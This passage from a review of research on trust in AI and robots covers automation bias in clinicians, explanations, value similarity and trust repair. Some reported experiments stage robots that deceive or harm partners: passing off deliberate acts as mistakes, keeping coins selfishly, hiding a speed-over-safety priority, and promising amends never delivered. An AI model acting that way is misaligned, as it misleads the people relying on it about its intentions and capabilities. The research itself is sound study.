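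An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. In a smaller experiment that Sánchez cites, ten breast-screening readers found 71 per cent of certain cancers unaided, but 39 per cent when they used an AI that did not flag those cancers.

### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model's advice can come with reasons written in ordinary medical prose, whereas doctors must interpret the colours of a heatmap themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of language-model advice in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put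 errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

Blinded physicians scored each participant's reasoning. Participants averaged 84.9 per cent when the recommendations were error-free and 73.3 per cent when some contained errors, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Participants did not have to look at the recommendations, but about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

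The training evidently did not fully protect the physicians from flawed AI advice. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that radiologists diagnosed more accurately when a language model gave step-by-step reasoning with its diagnosis. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who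 saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than the diagnosis. The list did not significantly improve accuracy compared with working without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists tell when the model was wrong, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 30 per cent of cases with the reasoning and in 63 to 80 per cent with the list. With the nearly bare diagnosis they did so in 25 to 31 per cent, so the reasoning was no safer than hardly any explanation.

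Some of the benefit came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it did not. An analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but there was no significant advantage in the cases where the advice was equally correct in every format. The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so none of the formats produced the complementary performance that Bansal and colleagues looked for.

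Citations can make wrong advice harder to resist. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance (2026)* reports that help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians who were wrong switched to the model's correct answer 77 per cent of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34 per cent when it did not, while those who were right switched to a wrong answer 65 per cent of the time with a citation and 8 per cent without. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong advice was therefore 12 points with citations, compared with 26 without.

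Kim and colleagues found that links to sources made people less likely to agree with wrong answers. The two results may not conflict, because Kim's team added links at random to the same questions, whereas the physicians' figures compare questions where a citation supported the advice with questions where none did. Those questions may have differed in other ways.

### Who resists bad advice

Doctors were harder to mislead in another experiment. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which wrong advice with a fluent explanation cut other participants' accuracy by about 21 per cent but left physicians' accuracy steady. Medical students in the same study deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy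 and confidence calibration*, likewise found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy among 111 medical students, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it.

Experience seems to help doctors when it lets them check an AI's answer, but it also reduces what they can gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians identify rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and biased output greatly reduced the gains. The doctors with the most to gain from an AI may often be the least able to notice when it is wrong.

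Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians an AI that wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. The physicians treated a series of patients and saw the results, which showed that both groups responded equally. Even with this feedback, they struggled to learn that the AI's classification was wrong.

An AI that is usually right can do a great deal of good even if clinicians seldom catch its errors. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions (2026)*, physicians without AI chose the best treatment for difficult cases only 47.1 per cent of the time. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists.

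Doctors who get used to working with AI may do worse without it. Jurors in Britain had worried that doctors would lose their skills, and Sánchez cites one study that supports this concern. At four Polish centres, endoscopists working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

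### What patients may want explanations for

The surveys' finding that the public wants explanations is consistent with the experiments' finding that doctors fail to use them, because different people answered different questions. Jurors chose between systems whose accuracy they already knew, whereas a clinician has a single recommendation and doesn't know whether it is right.

What clinicians say also differs from what they do. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey by Diprose and colleagues in which 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, although nobody asked them to give up any accuracy for it. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. They may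 have doubted the advice but had no better answer. The paper contrasts this result with a study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind, so the pattern varies between professions and tasks.

Patients may also want explanations for reasons unrelated to diagnostic accuracy. Ploug and colleagues argue that patients need enough information to contest a decision, including the main factors behind it, how well the system performs, whether anyone has tested it for bias, and who is responsible. Suppose a program ranks a patient low for a transplant because an old record lists her as a smoker. If she learns the reason, she can have the record corrected. An experiment that scores doctors' diagnoses would not measure this benefit.

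Explanations that don't help doctors with individual patients might still be useful in an audit. A doctor may dismiss a single heatmap that highlights the bones, but an inspector who looks at several hundred would probably notice that the model keeps responding to bones. One of the British jurors thought explanations of kidney matches were relevant only when a case had gone wrong and led to an enquiry.

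Some faults are almost impossible to detect one patient at a time. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program used past spending as a measure of illness, and because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it overlooked many Black patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of chosen patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A plain statement that the score depended on past spending would have given patients and regulators grounds to object.

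A patient who contests a decision needs a faithful explanation, one that gives the real reason for it. Otherwise she will base her appeal on a factor that played no part. Sánchez warns that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A language model could also produce a fluent but unfaithful explanation that satisfies the patient and still leaves her unable to challenge the decision.

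The Danish respondents' first demand, a responsible physician, also gives the patient someone to question and perhaps to sue, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. Responsibility doesn't make the physician better at spotting errors, though, and Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. The body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Sánchez endorses a proposal that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, giving reasons beyond the fact that the system produced it. A patient who later disputed the decision could then examine the doctor's reasons, even if the system could not provide an explanation.

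## Agents that share the user's values

Patients can rarely check how accurate a medical program is, and an explanation of its output may mean little to them. They may still be able to tell whether its priorities resemble their own, such as whether it ranks a longer life above a more comfortable one. Researchers who study attitudes to risk have argued since the 1990s that people in this position trust those who seem to share their values.

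### Institutions that people cannot check

Most people who live near a nuclear waste site can't assess its engineering. According to a theory developed by Earle, Cvetkovich and Siegrist, they instead ask the easier question of whether the agency in charge would decide as they would. A resident who puts safety ahead of cost will trust an agency that seems to do the same. The shared values have to be salient, meaning relevant to the matter at hand, so supporting the same football team as the agency's director wouldn't increase the resident's trust.

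Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, tested the theory in a survey of students at the University of Zurich. They proposed that shared values create trust, and that trust makes a technology seem less risky and more beneficial. This model fitted the students' answers about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener very well.

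*Test of a Trust and Confidence Model* (Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, 2003) distinguished trust based on shared values from "confidence" based on past performance. Both count as trust in Lee and See's sense, and the first includes much of what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence and integrity. In a survey of 1,313 Swiss citizens, both affected people's willingness to accept electromagnetic fields in their neighbourhood, but past performance was only weakly linked to confidence. The researchers suggested that people knew too little about electromagnetic fields to judge anyone's record, and so relied on values to judge that as well.

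Surveys can't show that shared values cause trust. Earle and Cvetkovich found correlations of 0.66 and 0.68 between people's trust in a nuclear waste agency and how similar they thought its values were to their own. But people who already trust an agency may assume that it shares their values. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, Siegrist (2021) concedes that most of the studies are surveys and provide little evidence about causes.

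Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) ran an experiment that varied advisers' values and accuracy separately, reported in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*. They asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving and mining. Each student saw estimates from two advisers, one from a government agency and one from a consumer organisation. One adviser's errors had a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the true figure, and the other's 20 per cent. A short text showed how each adviser had responded to five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". One adviser had given the same answers as the student, and the other the opposite answers. The students learnt the true risk after each of the first 16 estimates, but not after the last 16.

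In those last 16 estimates, the students gave more weight to the accurate adviser, and afterwards said they trusted that adviser more. They also trusted and followed an adviser more if the adviser shared their values. The two effects were independent, so values still mattered to students who had seen how accurate each adviser was. The correlation between perceived similarity and stated trust was only 0.25 or 0.30, depending on which organisation gave the better advice.

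Students had no good reason to place extra trust in like-minded advisers, because an adviser's opinion of money has no bearing on how many scuba divers die, and the researchers had assigned values without regard to accuracy. Favouring the like-minded adviser made students' estimates worse when that adviser was the less accurate one, and brought no benefit beyond what accuracy alone would have justified when it was the more accurate one. This bias added to an existing error, since students already gave the more accurate adviser too little weight. With errors of 5 and 20 per cent, that adviser should get about 94 per cent of the weight, but on the researchers' measure the students gave it roughly 60 per cent.

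It is also uncertain whether people rely on trust because they lack knowledge. In 2000, Siegrist and Cvetkovich reported that people with more confidence in the authorities perceived lower risk only for hazards they felt they knew little about. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, compared with the original 90 students and 25 hazards, and their results contradicted the earlier finding. Further analyses, which they had not planned in detail, suggested that people rely on the authorities when they feel they have too little personal control. A passenger in a self-driving car may understand the car well and still feel this lack of control. However, the study measured confidence in the authorities' competence, so it doesn't test whether shared values create trust.

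### Five agents and a hostage rescue

In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) tested whether the theory applies to artificial agents. Their 89 participants first completed a questionnaire that ranks ten broad values, including security, self-direction, benevolence, achievement and hedonism. The researchers then prepared five agents for each participant. The first agent promoted the participant's two highest-ranked values, the second promoted the next two, and so on down to the two lowest.

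The participants imagined they were about to enter a building to free a hostage. In an online chat, each agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear and an armoured shield. The agents differed only in the advice that followed. For example, an agent promoting security and self-direction advised handing the kidnapper to the police in accordance with national security laws, but let the participant choose the equipment. After hearing from each agent, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

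Participants rated both the second and the third agent as more similar to themselves than the first, which was supposed to be the closest match. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore compared trust with perceived similarity rather than with the intended order.

Perceived value similarity and trust were moderately correlated, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.46. Leaving ties aside, an agent rated higher than another for similarity was also rated higher for trust about 73 per cent of the time. In a linear regression, perceived similarity explained 30.8 per cent of the variance in trust, and its predictions were typically wrong by about one point on a five-point scale.

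At the end, participants chose one agent to take into the building, and more than 72 per cent chose the one they had rated highest for similarity and trust. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42 per cent mentioned common values and 23 per cent said the agent's advice was balanced.

If the intended order had worked, the experiment could have shown that giving an agent the user's values raises trust. With perceived similarity, trust could be the cause, because a participant who trusts an agent may conclude that it thinks as she does. Good advice could also raise both ratings. Some of the correlation may come from differences between people, because the analysis appears to pool about five pairs of ratings from each participant. Someone who rates every agent highly on everything would add to the correlation without preferring the agents that resemble her.

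Perceived ability could also have influenced both ratings. Mehrotra and colleagues did not measure it because they reasoned that all five agents had the same factual knowledge. But agents with the same knowledge can still seem more or less competent. If an agent's advice on a hostage rescue focused on enjoying life, a participant might well think it foolish, whatever her own values were.

Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the predicted order did not hold partly because the questionnaire measured values in general, while the rescue made some values more relevant. Participants who found the second agent more similar than the first had often ranked self-direction and universalism highest, but security probably seemed more important with a gunman in the building. Participants may also have read different values into the advice than the researchers intended. The first suggestion fits the theory,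 which is about salient values, but the theory will be hard to disprove if researchers decide which values were salient only after seeing the results.

### Moral agreement with medical AI and cars

Yokoi and Nakayachi avoided this difficulty by asking people about one specific decision and varying whether a machine agreed with them. They began with medicine in *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust* (2018), which tested whether value similarity affects trust in AI. Earlier work had linked that trust to the AI's perceived ability and integrity. Participants imagined an AI or a human that either shared their policy on medical treatment or did not. In a study of 165 people, a shared policy raised trust in both the AI and the human, although people trusted the AI less overall. A second study of 139 people mostly reproduced these results.

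Yokoi and Nakayachi then studied self-driving cars, using versions of the trolley problem. In one, for instance, a car is about to hit five people and can avoid them only by changing lanes and hitting one. A utilitarian aims at the greatest good and would change lanes. A deontologist, as they use the term, condemns deliberate harm and would have the car stay in its lane. Participants said which decision they preferred, then read that the car had made the same decision or the opposite one, and answered three questions about their trust in it.

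Yokoi and Nakayachi report the first three experiments in *Trust in Autonomous Cars* (2021). In two later experiments, reported in *The Effect of Value Similarity on Trust in the Automation Systems* (2021), they changed the dilemma and included an AI that decides which hospital patients to treat first. A short article with almost the same title as the first paper, *Trust in autonomous cars* (2021), reports their repeat of the woman-and-baby dilemma with a larger sample.

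| Participants | Choice facing the machine | Effect of agreement on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 128 students | Car hits five people, or changes lanes and hits one | Utilitarian agreement raised it |
| 71 students | Car hits five people, or changes lanes and hits a woman and baby | No clear effect of deontological agreement |
| 196 students | Same as above | No clear effect of deontological agreement |
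| 270 students | Car hits two people, or changes lanes and hits one | Both kinds raised it |
| 605 graduates | AI treats one patient already in hospital, or two who arrive later | Both kinds raised it |
| 609 graduates | Car hits five people, or changes lanes and hits a woman and baby | Both kinds raised it |

In the first three experiments, only utilitarian agreement seemed to matter, most likely because the second and third were too small. The 71 students in the second experiment were spread over at least four conditions, with fewer than 20 in each, because the researchers also varied whether the driver was a car or a human. The same dilemma produced a clear effect with 609 people, but they were graduates from the general public rather than students, so the change of population may have contributed. In *自動運転車に対する信頼の規定因の検討* ("Determinants of trust in self-driving cars"), a summary of his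 doctoral thesis, Yokoi concludes that both kinds of agreement raise trust, though the effect of deontological agreement may depend on the scenario.

"Deontological" may also be the wrong word for what people shared with the car in the woman-and-baby dilemma. Many participants probably wanted to protect the baby and had no general objection to deliberate harm. If so, they agreed with the car about what to do but did not share its moral principle.

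These experiments are better evidence of cause than the hostage study, because the researchers decided whether the car agreed with each participant. But participants only read about the car and said how much they trusted it, so the results don't show whether they would ride in it. The results also don't show how much agreement matters compared with ability. Yokoi acknowledges that none of the thesis experiments compared agreement with safety or driving accuracy. Twyman and colleagues had varied both values and accuracy, but with human advisers.

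In the first set of experiments, people who preferred the deontological action trusted the car less than a human driver, even when the car took that action. In the study of 609 people, Yokoi and Nakayachi found that participants thought the car couldn't sympathize with its potential victims, and linked this belief to lower trust.

A Chinese experiment with 200 people had a different result. *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching on trust* (2023) reports that pairing a utilitarian person with a deontological car led to more trust than a matching pair did, and attributes this to self-interest. The paper also describes utilitarianism as the view that people are selfish and use morality to seek profit. This is almost the opposite of Yokoi and Nakayachi's definition, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. Self-interest could still be part of the explanation.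 Someone may approve of sacrificing one person to save five but not want to ride in a car that might sacrifice her. She would then trust a car that protected her more than one that shared her principles.

Even if agreement raises trust, a manufacturer would struggle to design a car that agrees with its users. About 80 per cent of participants preferred the utilitarian choice in the first car experiment, but between 60 and 80 per cent preferred the deontological one when changing lanes meant hitting a woman and baby. A car designed around people's answers to one dilemma would therefore disagree with many of them about another.

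### Robots that adapt to a user's priorities

Alternatively, the machine can learn each user's priorities as they work together. Bhat and co-workers studied this with a simulated military search, in which the user directs a soldier through a series of buildings, some of which contain gunmen. At each building, a drone reports the chance of a threat, and a recommendation system, which the researchers call a robot, advises whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle protects the soldier but takes time to deploy, so users must weigh the soldier's health against the length of the mission.

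Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, represent a user's priorities by a weight *w* on health, between 0 and 1, and a weight of 1 − *w* on time. In their computer simulation, meeting a threat unprotected costs 10 units of health and using the vehicle costs 10 units of time. If the chance of a threat is *p*, the expected cost of going in unprotected is 10*wp*, and the cost of using the vehicle is 10(1 − *w*). The vehicle is therefore worth using when:

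*p* > (1 − *w*) / *w*

A user with a health weight of 0.7 should want the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat exceeds 43 per cent. A robot with a weight of 0.5 has a threshold of 100 per cent, so on this calculation it would never recommend the vehicle. The user and the robot could therefore favour different actions even if they estimated the same chance of a threat.

In the simulation, differing priorities reduced trust mainly when threats were common. Simulated users updated their trust by counting successes and failures, as in the Beta model. A recommendation counted as a success if it turned out at least as well as the alternative, judged by the user's priorities. If the robot always advises going in unprotected and the user's health weight is 0.7, the advice fails whenever there is a gunman inside. That happens 30 per cent of the time when threats are rare and 70 per cent when they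 are common. When threats are rare, the user therefore seldom has reason to notice that the robot's priorities differ from hers.

Shared priorities did not always produce trust either. Trust was generally very low when the user and the robot were both extremely cautious, because the robot recommended the vehicle even when the danger was slight, the building usually turned out to be empty, and the user counted the delay as a failure. The simulation assumes that people judge the robot's advice by their own priorities, so these results are not evidence that real people lose trust in a robot whose priorities differ from theirs.

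*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports two experiments with real users, one with 30 students and one with 24. Each student completed three missions of 40 buildings, each with a different version of the robot, in varying order. The first version had fixed priorities and assumed that the user shared them. The second estimated the user's priorities to predict her behaviour, but still based its advice on its own. The third adopted the user's estimated priorities. The robot estimated these priorities from the user's choices. For example, if she called for the vehicle when the danger was small, it raised its estimate of the weight she put on health.

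In the first experiment, the robot began with a good estimate of typical priorities, based on earlier participants from the same population. In the second, it began by treating every possible weight as equally likely.

| | Fixed priorities | Learns but keeps its own | Adapts to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate (30 people)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
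| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting estimate (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adapting to the user raised trust only when the robot had no good starting estimate of the user's priorities. When it had a good estimate, users trusted all three versions about equally, presumably because the robot's priorities were already close to those of most students. Users even said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the fixed one. Bhat and Shi suggest that its small adjustments made it less predictable. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on 12 engineering students, also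 found the most trust in the adaptive robot. It adds little independent support, because the researchers were still collecting data and the 12 students may be among the 24 in the later study.

Team performance did not differ significantly between the versions in either experiment. The performance score combined the soldier's remaining health and the remaining time, weighted by the priorities each user had stated before the mission, so a robot that adopted those priorities should have scored well. With only 24 people, the second experiment could have been too small to detect a real improvement. The users still thought they had performed better with the adaptive robot, and found it less frustrating.

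Bhat and colleagues' explanation is that users could make good decisions without the robot because they could see the drone's report and the time each option would take. Their choices were much the same whichever version they had, and the adaptive robot learnt to recommend what they were going to do anyway. The rise from 28 to 36 recommendations followed therefore reflects how well the robot predicted its users more than how much it influenced them. Similarly, drivers in Li and colleagues' simulator followed a car's advice about as often as it was right.

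Users may also have mistaken the robot's different priorities for a lack of ability. In the second experiment, 23 of the 40 buildings contained a threat. A robot that gave health and time equal weight would often have advised going in unprotected, and users who followed that advice lost health. Nobody had told them which version they were using, so they could have concluded that it was bad at judging danger. The researchers measured only overall trust, which doesn't show whether users doubted the robot's priorities or its competence.

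A robot that infers priorities from choices can also learn its users' mistakes. Someone who overestimates the danger will call for the vehicle as often as someone who cares a lot about health, and the robot may mistake that error for a value. Bhat and Shi describe simulations by Milli and colleagues in which people acted irrationally and a robot served them better by following an estimate of their underlying preferences than by obeying their orders. But this approach depends on the robot being able to tell preferences from mistakes.

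Bhat and colleagues accept that a user's values may not be best for the task, and suggest that a robot might do better to match them only partly. Bhat and Shi give the example of a rehabilitation robot that has to balance a patient's tolerance for pain against her long-term health. If the robot learnt from her choices that she disliked painful exercises and stopped recommending them, she might trust it more but recover more slowly.

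## Robots that fail by mistake and robots that fail by choice

Users in Bhat and colleagues' simulated military search couldn't tell whether a robot's bad advice came from poor judgement or from different priorities. Other researchers have staged trust violations, events that lower trust, in which the cause is clear, and varied that cause. In one version the robot fails at its task, and in the other it pursues another goal in a way that harms its partner. If people cared only about results, two equally harmful failures should reduce trust equally.

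### Equal losses in a search game

Zahra Rezaei Khavas, Paul Robinette and their co-workers designed an online game to test this, described in *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022). Over ten rounds, a player and a robot search a grid for hidden targets. The robot can collect three types of target, each with a different effect on the team's score and the robot's own.

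| Target | Team score | Robot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 |

The researchers expected players to see a robot that collects red circles as incompetent, and one that collects pink triangles as unethical. Players can't watch the robot search. After each round they decide whether to add its score to the team's or discard it, and only then learn what it collected. Their decision depends on what they expect of the robot, so the researchers treat it as a behavioural measure of trust. After the last round, players fill in a questionnaire that separates performance trust, which is close to ability, from moral trust, which covers benevolence and integrity.

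The team loses the same amount whichever bad target the robot takes. But when the robot takes a triangle, it gains what the team loses, so the player also falls behind the robot. A player who dislikes being overtaken might resent this even if she thought the robot had taken the triangle by accident.

About 100 people played the online version. Trivedi and her co-authors report only a preliminary result, that moral violations had a significant effect on trust. This doesn't establish that moral violations damaged trust more than incompetence did.

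Nagy's (2023) master's thesis, *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, describes a later version by Robinette's team in which the robot's motive is clearer. The player and a robot called Pepper each search a maze for gold coins, then choose separately whether to put their coins towards a team score or keep them. The team score depends on the product of the two contributions, so it is zero if either partner contributes nothing. Pepper proposes working as a team and contributes its coins for three rounds. After that, the team score is zero whether Pepper is clumsy or selfish. The clumsy Pepper finds no coins, so it has none to contribute, while the selfish Pepper finds between three and five coins a round and keeps them.

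According to Nagy's summary of the team's findings, the clumsy robot lost more performance trust in the questionnaires, the selfish robot lost more moral trust, and players shared their coins less often with the selfish robot. Yet sharing was equally futile with both, so a player who expected every round to go like the last one should have stopped sharing with either. Players may have shared more with the clumsy robot because they hoped it would soon find some coins, or because they were more willing to waste their own on a partner that seemed to be trying.

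Nagy repeated the coin game with just over 200 people. The selfish robot again did more damage than the clumsy one to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with it in future. Performance trust did not differ between the two robots, although the selfish one had found 16 coins in the last four rounds and the clumsy one none. This may be because the performance half of the questionnaire includes questions about whether the robot is reliable and dependable as well as whether it is skilled. A robot that finds coins but keeps them is skilled but not dependable, which Mayer and colleagues would have counted against its integrity.

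### Missing a threat or choosing the faster route

Robots that hoard coins are a rather artificial example. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* that greed and deceit are unrealistic motives for a machine. A robot is more likely to harm someone because its designers prioritised another reasonable goal. For example, security robots that patrol car parks may prevent break-ins but intrude on people's privacy.

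Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, carried out two scouting missions in a computer simulation. They had to search for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible in an area that contained explosives. A partner with a sensor led the way. Half the students had a human soldier as their partner, and the other half had a four-legged robot, which a hidden researcher controlled.

The partner first guided the student safely around an explosive. Later, another went off a few metres ahead, without hurting anyone, and the partner explained what had happened. In one mission, it admitted that it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the student had been in danger. Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 before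 the explosion, after it, and after the explanation.

| Partner's explanation | Rating | Before explosion | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the threat | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chose the faster route | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

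Until they heard an explanation, the students mainly doubted the partner's ability. After learning that it had missed the threat, they rated its ability, benevolence and integrity higher, with the last two almost back to their starting levels. Learning instead that it had chosen the faster route partly restored their rating of its ability, left integrity about the same, and lowered benevolence further.

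Kox and colleagues had not expected the partner's perceived ability to recover after it admitted that its equipment was inadequate. They suggest that some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. The admission may also have worked as an apology. The other explanation did not admit any failure, so the two explanations differed in more than the cause of the danger.

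Every group received an explanation, so ratings of the robot's ability might have recovered without one as the students walked on and nothing else exploded. That can't explain why benevolence ratings rose in one mission and fell in the other. But the robot that chose speed also hadn't disclosed its priorities until someone was in danger, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have seemed dishonest. Telling students about the trade-off at the start might have softened their reaction.

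The pattern was the same for human and robot partners. Kox and her co-authors had predicted that people would forgive a human's error more readily than a robot's, and a robot's choice more readily than a human's. They based this partly on work by Hidalgo and colleagues, who concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. But the experiment had only 22 students in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Both partners were characters on a screen, which may also have made the human seem less human.

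The students had to stay close to their partner whatever they thought of it, so the experiment did not measure reliance. The closest measure was whether students said they would take the same partner on another mission. The average answer was about 3.0 for the partner that missed the threat and 2.5 for the one that chose speed, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Where poor skill did the most damage

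Experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory suggest the opposite. In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (2022), Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues had 44 people play a version of the trust game for real money. In each of five rounds, the participant lent a partner between $1 and $13. The partner used the loan to run through a virtual maze collecting boxes, which earned money, and then decided how much to give back. The partner was either a person or a NAO, a small humanoid robot, but the researchers had recorded all its moves in advance.

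In the third and fourth rounds, the partner let the participant down. In the ability version, it ran into buildings and wandered into areas with no boxes. In the benevolence version, it collected mostly red boxes, which earned money only for itself. In the integrity version, it performed well but returned less than it had promised. The participant got the same amount back in every version.

Failures of ability lowered ratings of ability more than the other failures did. Ratings of benevolence and integrity also fell, but by similar amounts whatever the type of failure. People lent less as the game went on, and the type of failure did not significantly affect the amount. After the failures, they risked more money with the robot than with the human.

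Alarcon and colleagues warn that their sample was too small. Each of the six combinations of partner and failure had only about seven people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in lending. The failure of ability was also the easiest to recognise, because participants watched the partner perform badly for two minutes. When the partner returned less money than promised, they could not see why. They knew how many boxes it had collected but not how much money the boxes had earned, so they could have blamed the small return on bad luck.

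*Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context*, a later study from the same line of research, measured emotions. It reports that failures of ability affected people's negative feelings more than failures of integrity did. A robot's failure of ability also reduced positive feelings more than a human's did, whereas failures of integrity or benevolence reduced them more when a human was responsible. Kox and colleagues looked for this interaction and did not find it. But a person can be annoyed with a robot and still trust it, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

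### Apologies, denials and offers to make amends

Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust after a violation. In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati tested whether the best way to repair trust depends on why the robot broke a promise. Their 82 participants played ten rounds of a shooting game against a NAO robot called Echo. Occasionally, a player received a power-up and could use it either to score extra points or to immobilise the opponent for 15 seconds.

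Echo promised not to immobilise the participant but did so in the third round. It then exclaimed either that it had hit the wrong button or, triumphantly, that the participant was immobilised. At the end of the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

In the next round the participant received a power-up and could retaliate. Of those who had heard it was a mistake, 14 per cent immobilised Echo after an apology and 29 per cent after a denial. When Echo had celebrated, 30 per cent immobilised it after an apology and 60 per cent after a denial. The difference between mistake and intent had disappeared by the participants' second and third power-ups.

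In the questionnaire at the end of the game, trust averaged 3.54 on a seven-point scale when Echo had apologised for a mistake, 2.73 when it had denied one, and 2.88 when it had apologised for a deliberate act. People who had heard it deny a deliberate act were the most likely to retaliate, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of any other group. Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was an immediate, visceral response, whereas people had time to reflect before they filled in the questionnaire.

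The ratings partly resemble a 2004 result from Kim and colleagues, who showed people videos of job interviews with an accountant who had filed a client's taxes incorrectly. Viewers trusted the accountant more after an apology if the cause was ignorance of the tax code, but more after a denial if the accountant was accused of doing it deliberately. An apology admits guilt, and guilt matters more when the offence concerns integrity. Echo's apology for a deliberate act seems to have had this drawback. People who heard the apology agreed more strongly that the robot had lied to them (6.50 out of 7) than people who heard the robot deny the same act (5.05).

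The researchers had programmed Echo to immobilise every participant, so its excuse that it had hit the wrong button was false each time. Yet that excuse, followed by an apology, produced the highest trust. Dzindolet and colleagues' explanation of the soldier-detection aid's mistakes was true, but it too could raise trust in an aid that didn't deserve it. Sebo and colleagues warn that a robot that passes off a deliberate act as a mistake could mislead people about its capabilities and intentions.

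Offers to make amends raise a similar problem. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025), the published report of the coin game, compared an apology, a denial, an explanation, an offer of compensation, and silence. The offer of compensation worked best, raising both trust and willingness to work with the robot again. But Nagy's thesis shows that the clumsy robot only promised to find extra coins in the next round, and continued to find none. People apparently gave it credit for an offer it did not keep.

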